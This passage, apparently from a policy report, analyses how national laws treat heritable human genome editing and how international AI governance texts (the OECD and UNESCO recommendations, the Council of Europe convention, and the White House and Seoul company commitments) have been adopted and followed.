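| Indeterminate | 6 | 3 |
| No relevant policy | 56 | 18 |

Governments disagree about laboratory research, as they did over research cloning at the UN, but they hardly disagree about using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The five countries with exceptions to their bans are Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates. Each exception concerns treating or preventing disease, which is also the use most supporters of heritable editing propose.

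Two of the four researchers work at the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, so they had some reason to interpret unclear rules as bans. *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) includes the passages behind every coding, so anyone can check the researchers' judgement. Most of the codings look sound, but a few are generous. Chile counts as prohibiting heritable editing because its law bans "all eugenic practices". Benin counts because it forbids any method of assisted reproduction that its law does not mention. The entry for Russia relies on a statement that existing healthcare rules do not allow the technique. The Vatican is among the 75 because of a church instruction.

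### What the prohibitions rest on

The researchers counted a criminal statute and a professional guideline alike as a prohibition. Sorting the appendix by type of text separates the hard law from the soft:

| Basis of the prohibition | Countries |
|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention and a national text | 15 |
| Oviedo Convention alone | 14 |
| National law or regulation, without the convention | 34 |
| Guidelines or codes only | About 10 |
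| Drafts not yet in force (Ireland and Lebanon) | 2 |

About 63 of the 75 prohibitions therefore have some binding basis. In countries where the convention is the only binding basis, a doctor who implanted an edited embryo might not be committing a specific offence under national law, because the convention leaves penalties to each parliament.

More than 40 of the 75 countries rely on a text first adopted before 2012, when scientists were only beginning to develop CRISPR as an editing tool. The true number is probably higher, since many entries in the appendix are undated. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that most of the law in general does not mention gene editing because the technology did not exist when legislators wrote it. The 2015 summit statement cannot have caused the pre-2012 prohibitions, but it may have influenced some newer texts,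 such as India's 2017 ethics guidelines, which mention CRISPR and prohibit germline therapy "under the present state of knowledge".

The wording of the national rules gives better clues to their origins. Bulgaria, Croatia, Georgia, Greece and Lithuania have provisions that closely follow Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, including its list of permitted purposes. Burundi's 2018 health law and an undated guideline from the Democratic Republic of Congo share an odd phrase, that genetic manipulation must not "denature the human species". One was probably copied from the other, or both from a third text.

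Countries seem to have borrowed less from international declarations than from a binding treaty and from each other. Antigua and Barbuda's medical council endorses UNESCO's 1997 position on reproductive cloning in its code of ethics, and Cuba requires some uses of genetic data to be compatible with the UNESCO declaration. Neither country's text prohibits heritable editing.

### What the count leaves out

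A list of prohibitions does not show whether anyone enforces them. The appendix quotes some severe penalties, such as up to fifteen years in prison in Greece and between six months and five years in Poland, but it does not record inspections or prosecutions. The researchers also did not try to predict how judges would apply the texts. In *Response to Levrier* (2021), three of them, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, told a critic that they had categorised the documents as written, without examining each one in its national context. Judges may read a law differently from the government, as happened in Britain in 2001, when a judge decided that a law ministers had relied on for years did not cover cloned embryos.

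The 78 countries where the survey found a relevant policy make up about 40% of all countries. In the rest, the researchers either found no rule or did not look.

No later survey of the same breadth has replaced this one, but its count can be updated. China and Japan, which had only guidelines in 2020, have since passed criminal laws, although Japan's does not take effect until July 2027. Armenia, which had no recorded prohibition in the survey, joined the Oviedo Convention in 2025. At least 76 countries now prohibit heritable editing, about 66 of them through binding law. No country has loosened its rules. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that no law anywhere yet explicitly permits the practice.

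### The American rider

Baylis and colleagues counted the United States among the countries that prohibit heritable editing, but Congress has never made it a crime. The prohibition is a rider, a condition attached to a spending law. Congress first passed it in 2015, and it applies to the money that funds the FDA, the medicines regulator.

The rider interrupts the ordinary procedure for clinical trials. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA for an exemption from the approval rules. The exemption normally takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. Under the rider, the FDA may not spend money acknowledging an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". The law then treats the application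 as never received, so the 30 days never start. If the law only stopped the FDA from responding, the trial might begin by default.

The rider covers less than a criminal ban would, and it contains no prison sentence or fine. If someone implanted an edited embryo without applying to the FDA, prosecutors would have to use general drug law, and their case would depend on the agency's disputed claim that its powers extend to embryos. Privately funded laboratory work remains lawful, and *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that such research may not typically involve an FDA application.

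Congress also has to keep renewing the rider, because a spending law and its conditions normally expire after one fiscal year. Opponents can therefore end the prohibition by keeping the rider out of the next spending bill, without having to pass a law to repeal it.

In May 2019 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives left the rider out of its draft. According to Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?*, the challenge to the rider came from scientists, patient advocates and bioethicists who were mainly interested in mitochondrial replacement, also called three-person IVF, for women at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease. The rider covers both that technique and gene editing, so removing it would have lifted the restriction on both. On 4 June the full House Appropriations Committee restored the clause by bipartisan agreement.

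He Jiankui had made his announcement little more than six months earlier, which probably made members reluctant to be seen relaxing the rules. Even some supporters of the prohibition dislike the method. Marcy Darnovsky, who co-wrote the survey, called burying riders in budget bills a terrible way to make policy on altering the human genome.

The prohibition currently depends on a stopgap funding law. On 1 September, Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reported that the House had passed a bill to fund the government until 11 December 2026. The president signed it the following night (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* extends the previous year's funding under the same "authority and conditions", which carries riders over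 without repeating them.

For 2027, the House included the rider as Section 734 of the agriculture and FDA spending bill it passed on 4 June 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing its 2027 spending bills on 16 November. To keep the prohibition after 11 December, Congress has to include it in a full-year law or pass another stopgap.

This arrangement has nevertheless lasted more than a decade, through changes of president and of party control in Congress. This may be partly because Congress can keep the clause without a separate vote on the status of the embryo, the issue over which the cloning bills failed. Members who want a permanent ban and members who want to wait for better evidence can both accept renewing it for another year.

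### South Africa's guidelines

South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council, which sets ethical standards for health research, briefly appeared to loosen the norm when it included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines. Critics thought the council had opened the way to such research by setting conditions for it.

Scientists, legal scholars, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns and called for wider consultation. In 2025 the council withdrew the section. It has also said that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act authorises heritable editing as a therapy. The council was able to publish and withdraw its text within about a year because neither step needed a vote in parliament. It could also publish a new permissive section without a vote.

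Whether any guideline could have authorised the practice depends on Section 57 of the Act. Its heading concerns reproductive cloning, but it also forbids people to "manipulate any genetic material", including that of human eggs, sperm and embryos. The answer depends largely on the Act's definition of reproductive cloning, which is altering genes with the aim of reproducing a person and includes nuclear transfer and embryo splitting.

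The definition literally covers editing an embryo and implanting it, since that is manipulating genetic material to produce a child. On that interpretation, South Africa already prohibits heritable editing, and no ethics council can permit it. A lawyer could argue for a narrower interpretation based on the heading and the two examples, both of which are ways of making a copy. The Act would then prohibit cloning but have no clear rule on editing.

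Section 57's wording is difficult to interpret. Baylis and colleagues quoted it in their appendix but gave South Africa no coding. They coded a very similar Nigerian provision as indeterminate, and counted Nigeria as prohibiting heritable editing only because a separate rule on clinical trials bars gene therapy that changes a participant's germline. Zambia's version is clearer because it forbids manipulating genetic material "for the purpose of cloning a human being".

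In October 2026 scientists, lawyers and ethicists discussed heritable editing at a national dialogue in Pretoria. Michèle Ramsay, a geneticist at Wits University, explained that couples at risk of passing on a serious single-gene disorder can usually have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing would help only the very rare couples whose embryos would all inherit the disorder.

The lawyers Sheetal Soni and Donrich Thaldar wanted a legislative process that did not presume an outcome. Thaldar also drew on a recent South African ruling about choosing a child's sex during IVF to argue that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice could extend to heritable editing. If a court agreed, the government would have to justify any restriction, and even a clear statutory ban could be challenged.

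The dialogue did not decide whether to permit heritable editing, so South Africa again relies on an old cloning clause whose scope is uncertain. Experts and patient groups got the 2024 section reversed by objecting to it, without a court ruling or a new statute.

### New companies and better tools

In 2025, American entrepreneurs began founding companies to pursue embryo editing. By September 2026 one of them, Cathy Tie, was running Origin Genomics in New York. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. It was testing its technology on cells in the laboratory. By arguing that the law should be reconsidered, the company at least acknowledges that the law is an obstacle. A start-up that needs investors and future customers has more reason to try to change the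 rules than to evade them in secret, as He Jiankui did.

The technology has also improved. Unlike the original form of CRISPR, base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which avoids some of the damage a cut can cause. In 2025 doctors used it to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder by editing the child's body cells. In 2026, The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* covered experiments with base editing in human embryos, and KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* pictured similar work at the University of Cambridge.

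These advances weaken the safety argument against heritable editing, but scientists at the Pretoria dialogue explained that they do not remove it. Researchers still cannot reliably rule out unintended changes. They also cannot confirm that an edit has reached every relevant cell, because examining all of them would destroy the embryo. A sample might look perfect while the cells that go on to form the liver remain unedited.

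In 2025 scientific societies for cell and gene therapy responded by calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Their members treat patients by editing ordinary body cells, so another scandal over edited babies could damage their field. The 2019 proposal in *Nature* was for a shorter initial moratorium of about five years, after which each country could decide for itself under certain conditions. A fixed period is easy to verify, but it also lets companies plan for the date it ends.

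Others want enforcement. In a 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued that commercial interest was moving faster than basic science and oversight. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that they want governments to implement the principles that the American and British academies have already developed, and to build credible international oversight around them. Ross also blames American limits on federal funding for leaving much embryo research to private interests, which would mean that the Dickey Amendment helped create the industry that the FDA rider now holds back.

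There is little sign of the international oversight they want. The World Health Organization's 2021 framework called for a review of its recommendations after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found that none had appeared by the end of 2025. A promise to review counts in a text's favour on Floridi's checklist only if someone carries out the review.

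### Why the norm has held so far

The norm against heritable editing is holding. No country has expressly legalised the practice, and scientists who follow the field know of no further attempt since He Jiankui's. Binding law is part of the reason, since it prevents companies from operating openly in most of Europe and in many of the countries with advanced fertility clinics. But that law mostly came from earlier debates about IVF and cloning, so little of it resulted from the summit statements.

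Soft law has mattered more where statutes are weak. South African critics of the 2024 guidelines could point to a broad international consensus, although that consensus consisted largely of other countries' laws. In the United States, the summit statements may have made it easier for members of both parties to renew the rider, but the rider does not include the 2015 conditions on safety and societal consensus.

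Mitochondrial replacement suggests that once embryo editing is good enough to sell, clinics might offer it where no law forbids it, despite years of expert caution. Britain licenses mitochondrial replacement, while the American rider prevents clinical trials of it. Emma McDonald Kennedy, writing for the Center for Genetics and Society in November 2026, summarised an investigation by the news site STAT. It found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer the technique to foreign patients. Doctors also promote it for uses well beyond the mitochondrial diseases for which its advocates first proposed it.

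Embryo editing has not faced that test yet, because no clinic can show that it works safely. Technical difficulty is probably the main reason nobody is known to offer it in the many countries that have no rule on it.

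## The OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI

The two main international recommendations on AI, adopted by the OECD in 2019 and UNESCO in 2021, are not legally binding. Governments wrote them before most had any law on AI. European lawmakers later closely copied the OECD's definition of an AI system. UNESCO's members declared that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. EU law now bans social scoring, but the European Commission had proposed that ban before UNESCO's members voted.

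### What the OECD's members agreed

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* began with a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the text on 22 May 2019. Its five principles for anyone who builds or uses AI and its five recommendations for governments are together known as the OECD AI Principles.

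Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Governments should fund research, improve access to data and computing, adapt their regulations, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. Hardly anyone would object to these aims, and phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible and useful" soften the more demanding parts.

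The OECD can adopt decisions, which legally bind its members. For AI, it adopted a recommendation, which is a political commitment that governments should do their best to carry out.

The OECD's five-year review (2024) reports that all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered to the Recommendation on AI by December 2023. The EU had joined by May 2024. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025 (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI*, 2025). In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes non-adherents such as China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's text.

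Governments have a small practical reason to adhere to the OECD recommendation. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists adherence as a condition for new members of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that combined its work with the OECD's in 2024. Saudi Arabia joined the partnership in February 2026, eight months after adhering to the recommendation.

The OECD did better than most on Floridi's checklist, which may be why he made a partial exception for it. It told a named committee to report on implementation within five years. The committee did so in April 2024, and ministers revised the text the following month. They added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm, and addressed misuse and disinformation. The next report is due by 2029. After that, the committee may wait ten years between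 reports, which is a long interval given how quickly AI changes.

### The definition in three texts

The OECD's 2019 definition of AI covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. It fitted generative AI poorly, because chatbots and image generators produce content, so the OECD revised it on 8 November 2023.

The new wording soon appeared in two binding instruments. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a regulation of June 2024, applies directly to companies operating in the EU. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024.

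| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, since 2023 | Council of Europe convention, Article 2 | EU AI Act, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Method | Not stated | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Same | Same |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | Same as OECD 2023 | Same as OECD 2023 |
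| Effect of outputs | Influence real or virtual environments | "can influence" physical or virtual environments | "may influence" them | "can influence" them |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" of it | Systems "vary in their levels" of it | Same as OECD 2023 | "designed to operate with varying levels" of it |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | Same as OECD 2023 | System "may exhibit" it |

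The Council of Europe's negotiators adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system almost unchanged in their treaty. The accompanying *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that they used the November 2023 version, partly for its quality and partly because shared terms would help countries apply different AI rules consistently. They also drew on the OECD's work when they listed the stages of an AI system's life, from planning to retirement.

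The EU acknowledged less directly that it had drawn on the OECD's definition. A recital in the AI Act says that the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations, but doesn't name the OECD. The definition's wording is better evidence, because EU legislators are unlikely to have arrived at it independently. They used the OECD's 2023 language on objectives, inference and outputs, but kept its 2019 phrase about systems "designed to operate" with varying autonomy, which the OECD had since dropped.

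Influence may also have run from the EU to the OECD. The OECD was clearly the common source of the wording, but the governments that borrowed it had helped to write it. The EU takes part in the OECD's work, and its legislators were negotiating the AI Act while the OECD was revising its definition in 2023, so European officials had good reason to want a definition they could use.

The definition is also harder to change in the Council of Europe's convention than at the OECD. In 2023 the OECD adopted the new wording 23 days after a committee approved it, whereas an amendment to the convention takes effect only once every party has accepted it. If the OECD revises its definition again, the convention will probably keep the old one for years.

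### Borrowing a definition without the duties

A definition determines which systems a law covers but imposes no obligations itself. A spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants are both AI systems under the OECD's definition. The AI Act leaves the spam filter almost unregulated, but treats the ranking program as high-risk and imposes requirements on its provider and on the employer that uses it. A legislature could also use the same definition in a law that subsidises AI companies.

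The duties in the EU's AI Act depend on a separate classification by risk, whose tiers do not come from the OECD Principles. The Act bans a few practices, regulates high-risk systems heavily and requires some others to be transparent to users. It does not regulate most systems, and it has additional rules for general-purpose models.

Some duties in the AI Act and the convention resemble the OECD's text. Under the principles, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should have enough information to challenge its output. In many cases, the AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with AI, and parties to the convention must seek to ensure the same. The convention also requires measures that give people enough information to contest significant decisions. But the EU's 2016 data-protection regulation gave people a right to contest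 certain automated decisions three years before the OECD adopted its principles. These ideas are common, so their reappearance is much weaker evidence of borrowing than the reuse of a distinctive phrase.

The OECD's own review reports that Israel and the United Kingdom reflected the OECD principles in their national guidance, and that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye built AI strategies on them. The US standards agency used an OECD classification in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. These are mostly cases of one non-binding text influencing another. The review's two main examples of binding law are the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, and in both, the part lawmakers adopted was the OECD's definition of an AI system.

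### What UNESCO asks of its members

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted on 23 November 2021, is broader than the OECD's. It covers eleven policy areas, including health, education, gender, culture and the environment. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that UNESCO asked its members to apply the recommendation voluntarily, through legislation or other measures. The text is addressed to governments, though it also offers ethical guidance to companies.

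All 193 of UNESCO's members at the time supported its recommendation on AI. The United States and Israel had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and took no part in the adoption, so Golpayegani and colleagues overstate the support when they describe it as a consensus of all recognised countries.

A UNESCO recommendation places procedural duties on members that a declaration, such as the 1997 declaration on the human genome, does not. Under UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, each member must submit a recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year and later report on what it has done. This helps explain why Pasqua found a reporting duty where Floridi found no monitoring mechanism. The duty to report is binding, but a government can fulfil it by reporting that it has done very little.

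UNESCO has also developed a readiness assessment, in which a country examines its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure against the recommendation. UNESCO published Saudi Arabia's assessment in December 2024, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*. These assessments help governments that are starting from nothing, much as Langlois suggested for cloning. But a country can complete one without filling any of the gaps it finds in its law.

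Chile is the most promising case of a law based on the recommendation. Its government went through the assessment and introduced an AI bill in May 2024, which UNESCO said followed its recommendations. But the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, a structure much closer to the EU's AI Act than to anything UNESCO wrote.

The US withdrawal from UNESCO will probably change little for the recommendation, which the United States never voted for. The country rejoined in July 2023 but announced two years later that it would leave again, effective 31 December 2026. Its departure will end its duty to report and again leave the country with the most advanced AI companies outside the organisation. UNESCO will also lose the US contribution, about 8% of its budget, which could leave less money for helping other countries with assessments. The OECD Principles still have American support, since the United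 States remains an OECD member.

### Social scoring and mass surveillance

UNESCO's recommendation has one unusually firm sentence, which says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The sentence has no exceptions, but it does not define either practice, so a government can endorse it and maintain that its own cameras and databases do not count as either. China joined the consensus on the recommendation, although its police operate one of the world's largest camera networks.

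Article 5 of the AI Act is much more exact. It bans scoring people over time on the basis of their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to either of two results:

- unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one in which the data arose;
- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

A bank can therefore still use a person's repayment history to assess a loan application. The ban covers companies as well as public authorities. It has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

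UNESCO's non-binding sentence on mass surveillance covers more than the EU's enforceable AI Act, which bans only some of the tools for it. The Act prohibits facial-recognition databases built by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims, prevent serious threats such as terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in serious crimes. It does not apply to systems used only for national security or defence.

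UNESCO is unlikely to have inspired the EU's bans, because the European Commission proposed them in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted their text. The Commission's proposal prohibited social scoring by public authorities and restricted live facial recognition. In 2019, an EU expert group had already raised concerns about scoring citizens.

The Commission's proposal did not ban social scoring by private companies. Legislators added that ban later, after UNESCO's recommendation, whose wording is not limited to governments. But the EU's own data-protection authorities had called for a ban on all social scoring in June 2021, which makes them an earlier source and one closer to the legislators. Governments were still negotiating UNESCO's text that spring and summer, so UNESCO may have borrowed from the EU, if either borrowed at all. Most likely both were reacting to the same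 reports about China's social credit experiments. The cloning laws pose the same problem, because shared alarm over Dolly the sheep produced similar texts without one causing the other.

### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty devoted to AI, and its drafters listed the OECD and UNESCO recommendations among the texts they had taken into account. The EU and eleven countries from outside the organisation, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, joined the negotiations.

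Parties must adopt or keep measures to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for:

- assessment of risks, with testing where appropriate before first use;
- documentation of systems that could significantly affect human rights;
- a way for affected people to complain to an authority;
- independent oversight of compliance.

These are legal obligations, but governments have a great deal of freedom in how to meet them, and can do so partly through soft law. The explanatory report says that the convention creates no new human rights, and that a party may rely on laws it already has or on guidance and other non-binding measures.

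The treaty is binding, unlike UNESCO's recommendation, but its content is weaker. It leaves each party to decide whether to ban social scoring. Under Article 16, each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, and a government that makes the assessment and decides against a ban has complied. The preamble opposes repressive uses of AI such as "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", whereas UNESCO's members rejected mass surveillance without those qualifications.

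#### Companies, security and defence

The Council of Europe's convention on AI applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each government chooses between applying the treaty's principles and obligations and taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare its choice to the Council of Europe and can change it at any time. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes this distinction to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. The compromise allowed governments with very different views on regulating companies to sign the same text.

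The first declarations differ. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. An AI developer's duties will therefore depend on which country it operates in, even among parties to the treaty.

Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence, or research on systems not yet available for use unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption matters for frontier AI because developers discover many dangerous capabilities before they release a model.

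#### Not yet in force

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if all four came in December 2026, it would not apply until 1 April 2027.

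France, Germany and Italy have not signed the treaty separately. The Council of Europe says in a leaflet that the signatories include every G7 country, which is true only if the EU's signature counts for those three. The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. Six of the eleven countries outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate the treaty, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed it.

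Once the AI convention is in force, it will be hard to make a government comply with it. Parties must report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and no international court can rule on breaches. The Oviedo Convention obliges parties to provide sanctions, whereas the AI convention requires remedies for human rights violations only where a country's international obligations already call for them.

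The EU's ratification also changed little for companies there, because the AI Act already covered them. The treaty would matter more to a country that joined without an AI law of its own, but few such countries helped write it. No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in the negotiations. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council of Europe's AI committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

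### Rules in twenty middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the provisions that places without a frontier AI developer have adopted on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. The sample includes the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, and excludes the United States and China.

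Sixteen of the twenty governments addressed at least three of these four subjects, and eleven addressed all four. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required the developer of a general-purpose model to have it evaluated. Many had set up bodies to test models, but almost none of those bodies could act on what they found.

The study also found that three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions it did find were concentrated in guidance and strategies, where they have the fewest consequences. General-purpose AI is a narrower term than the OECD's "AI system", but the pattern is similar. Governments readily agree on definitions but are much slower to impose duties on the companies that build the technology.

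Nearly four times as many prohibitions concerned what someone does with an AI system as what the system can do. UNESCO's sentence on social scoring concerns use. A rule about use is easier to write, but an authority can usually enforce it only after somebody has misused the system.

The findings are current only to July 2026, and some of the countries may soon have stronger laws. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. The researchers counted provisions, so a minor rule has the same weight as a major one, and they describe their article as a working draft.

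Golpayegani and colleagues compared 13 international documents published between 2018 and August 2025, including the OECD and UNESCO recommendations. They found 157 distinct concepts, which they grouped into ten themes. Only one of the 13, the AI Act, was a regulation. They conclude that governments need to move beyond high-level principles to better-coordinated rules. Their method can show that international bodies share a vocabulary, but not which bodies borrowed it from others. Eight of the documents came from EU bodies, so the vocabulary may be less widely shared outside Europe than the comparison suggests.

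### The four tests

| | OECD Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake in law | Yes, for the definition | No clear case | One ratification, by the EU, which already had a law |
| Penalty | None | None | None specified, and not yet in force |
| Change in conduct | Many policies, uncertain cause | Completed assessments | Too early |
| Attribution | Strong for the definition, weak for the rest | Weak | Too early |

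According to the OECD's *AI principles*, by May 2023 governments had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives that "follow" the principles, across more than 70 jurisdictions. The number comes from a twice-yearly survey in which national officials describe their own AI policies. The principles include investing in research and training workers, so almost any AI policy is consistent with at least one of them.

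Jurisdictions that had not adhered to the OECD principles also made AI policy, which allows a rough comparison. They accounted for about 170 of the 1,020 initiatives in the database in January 2024. China published a national AI plan in 2017, two years before the principles existed. By early 2024, 41 of the 46 adhering countries had a national AI strategy, but the arrival of powerful AI gave governments enough reason to write one. The OECD probably influenced the vocabulary and organisation of these strategies more than governments' decisions to write them.

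UNESCO's recommendation may have had more effect in countries with few AI experts, where a readiness assessment can set the agenda for a new ministry or committee. That effect would appear first in strategies and draft bills, so the lack of a clear statute after five years does not rule it out. The recommendation is less likely to have limited surveillance. The governments most likely to practise surveillance already had the technology when they endorsed the text, and no government is known to have ended a surveillance programme because of the recommendation.

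## What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024 and what they did

The OECD and UNESCO recommendations were agreements between governments, but in 2023 and 2024 governments also asked the companies that build frontier AI to make promises. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, and an overlapping group of sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. There is no penalty for breaking any of these promises. Most of the Seoul signatories published the safety frameworks they had promised, but several leading developers have since weakened their frameworks' provisions on stopping.

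### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with governments and each other;
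3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

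The companies intended to keep these promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The document calls the promises a first step towards binding obligations. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Apple signed in July 2024. Judged by Floridi's checklist, the text rightly announced that law should follow, but it set no timetable and made nobody responsible for checking compliance.

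The scope was narrower than the list suggests. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it meant only those more powerful overall than anything already released, so a company that merely caught up with GPT-4 owed nothing for that model. The September version compared each new model with the company's own best one instead, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

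### Sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, drawing the wording from their text. They then searched only what the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024 for evidence that each company had met each indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

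The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, so the promise was a poor fit for them, and describing defences in detail may help thieves. But each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Companies also scored poorly on bounties for outside researchers, at 34%.

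The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but it was inflated because companies that make no models for generating sound or images passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

Other indicators were so vague that a pass means little. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

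The study measures what companies disclose, not whether they comply. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish anything about their models, so a company could have excellent security, publish nothing about it and score zero. The scores also can't show what companies would have done without the promise. For example, all sixteen reported their models' capabilities, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories did better because their business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the White House partly recruited companies that were already doing what it asked. The researchers recommend that companies report publicly, about six months after signing, on what they have done and whether the promise changed it.

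### Bletchley, the G7 and Seoul

Companies made the White House commitments to one government, but two international texts followed within months. In October 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima process. It contains eleven commitments on subjects such as risk management and transparency, but companies did not sign it, although they had signed the American list. Governments including those of the United States and China adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. The declaration recognised the risks of frontier AI and called for cooperation, but it contained no requirement specific enough to check whether a company had met it.

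At the next summit, in Seoul, both governments and companies made promises. Ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed a separate text: nine from the United States, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, China and France.

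AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company undertook to:

- assess its models' risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so;
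- publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

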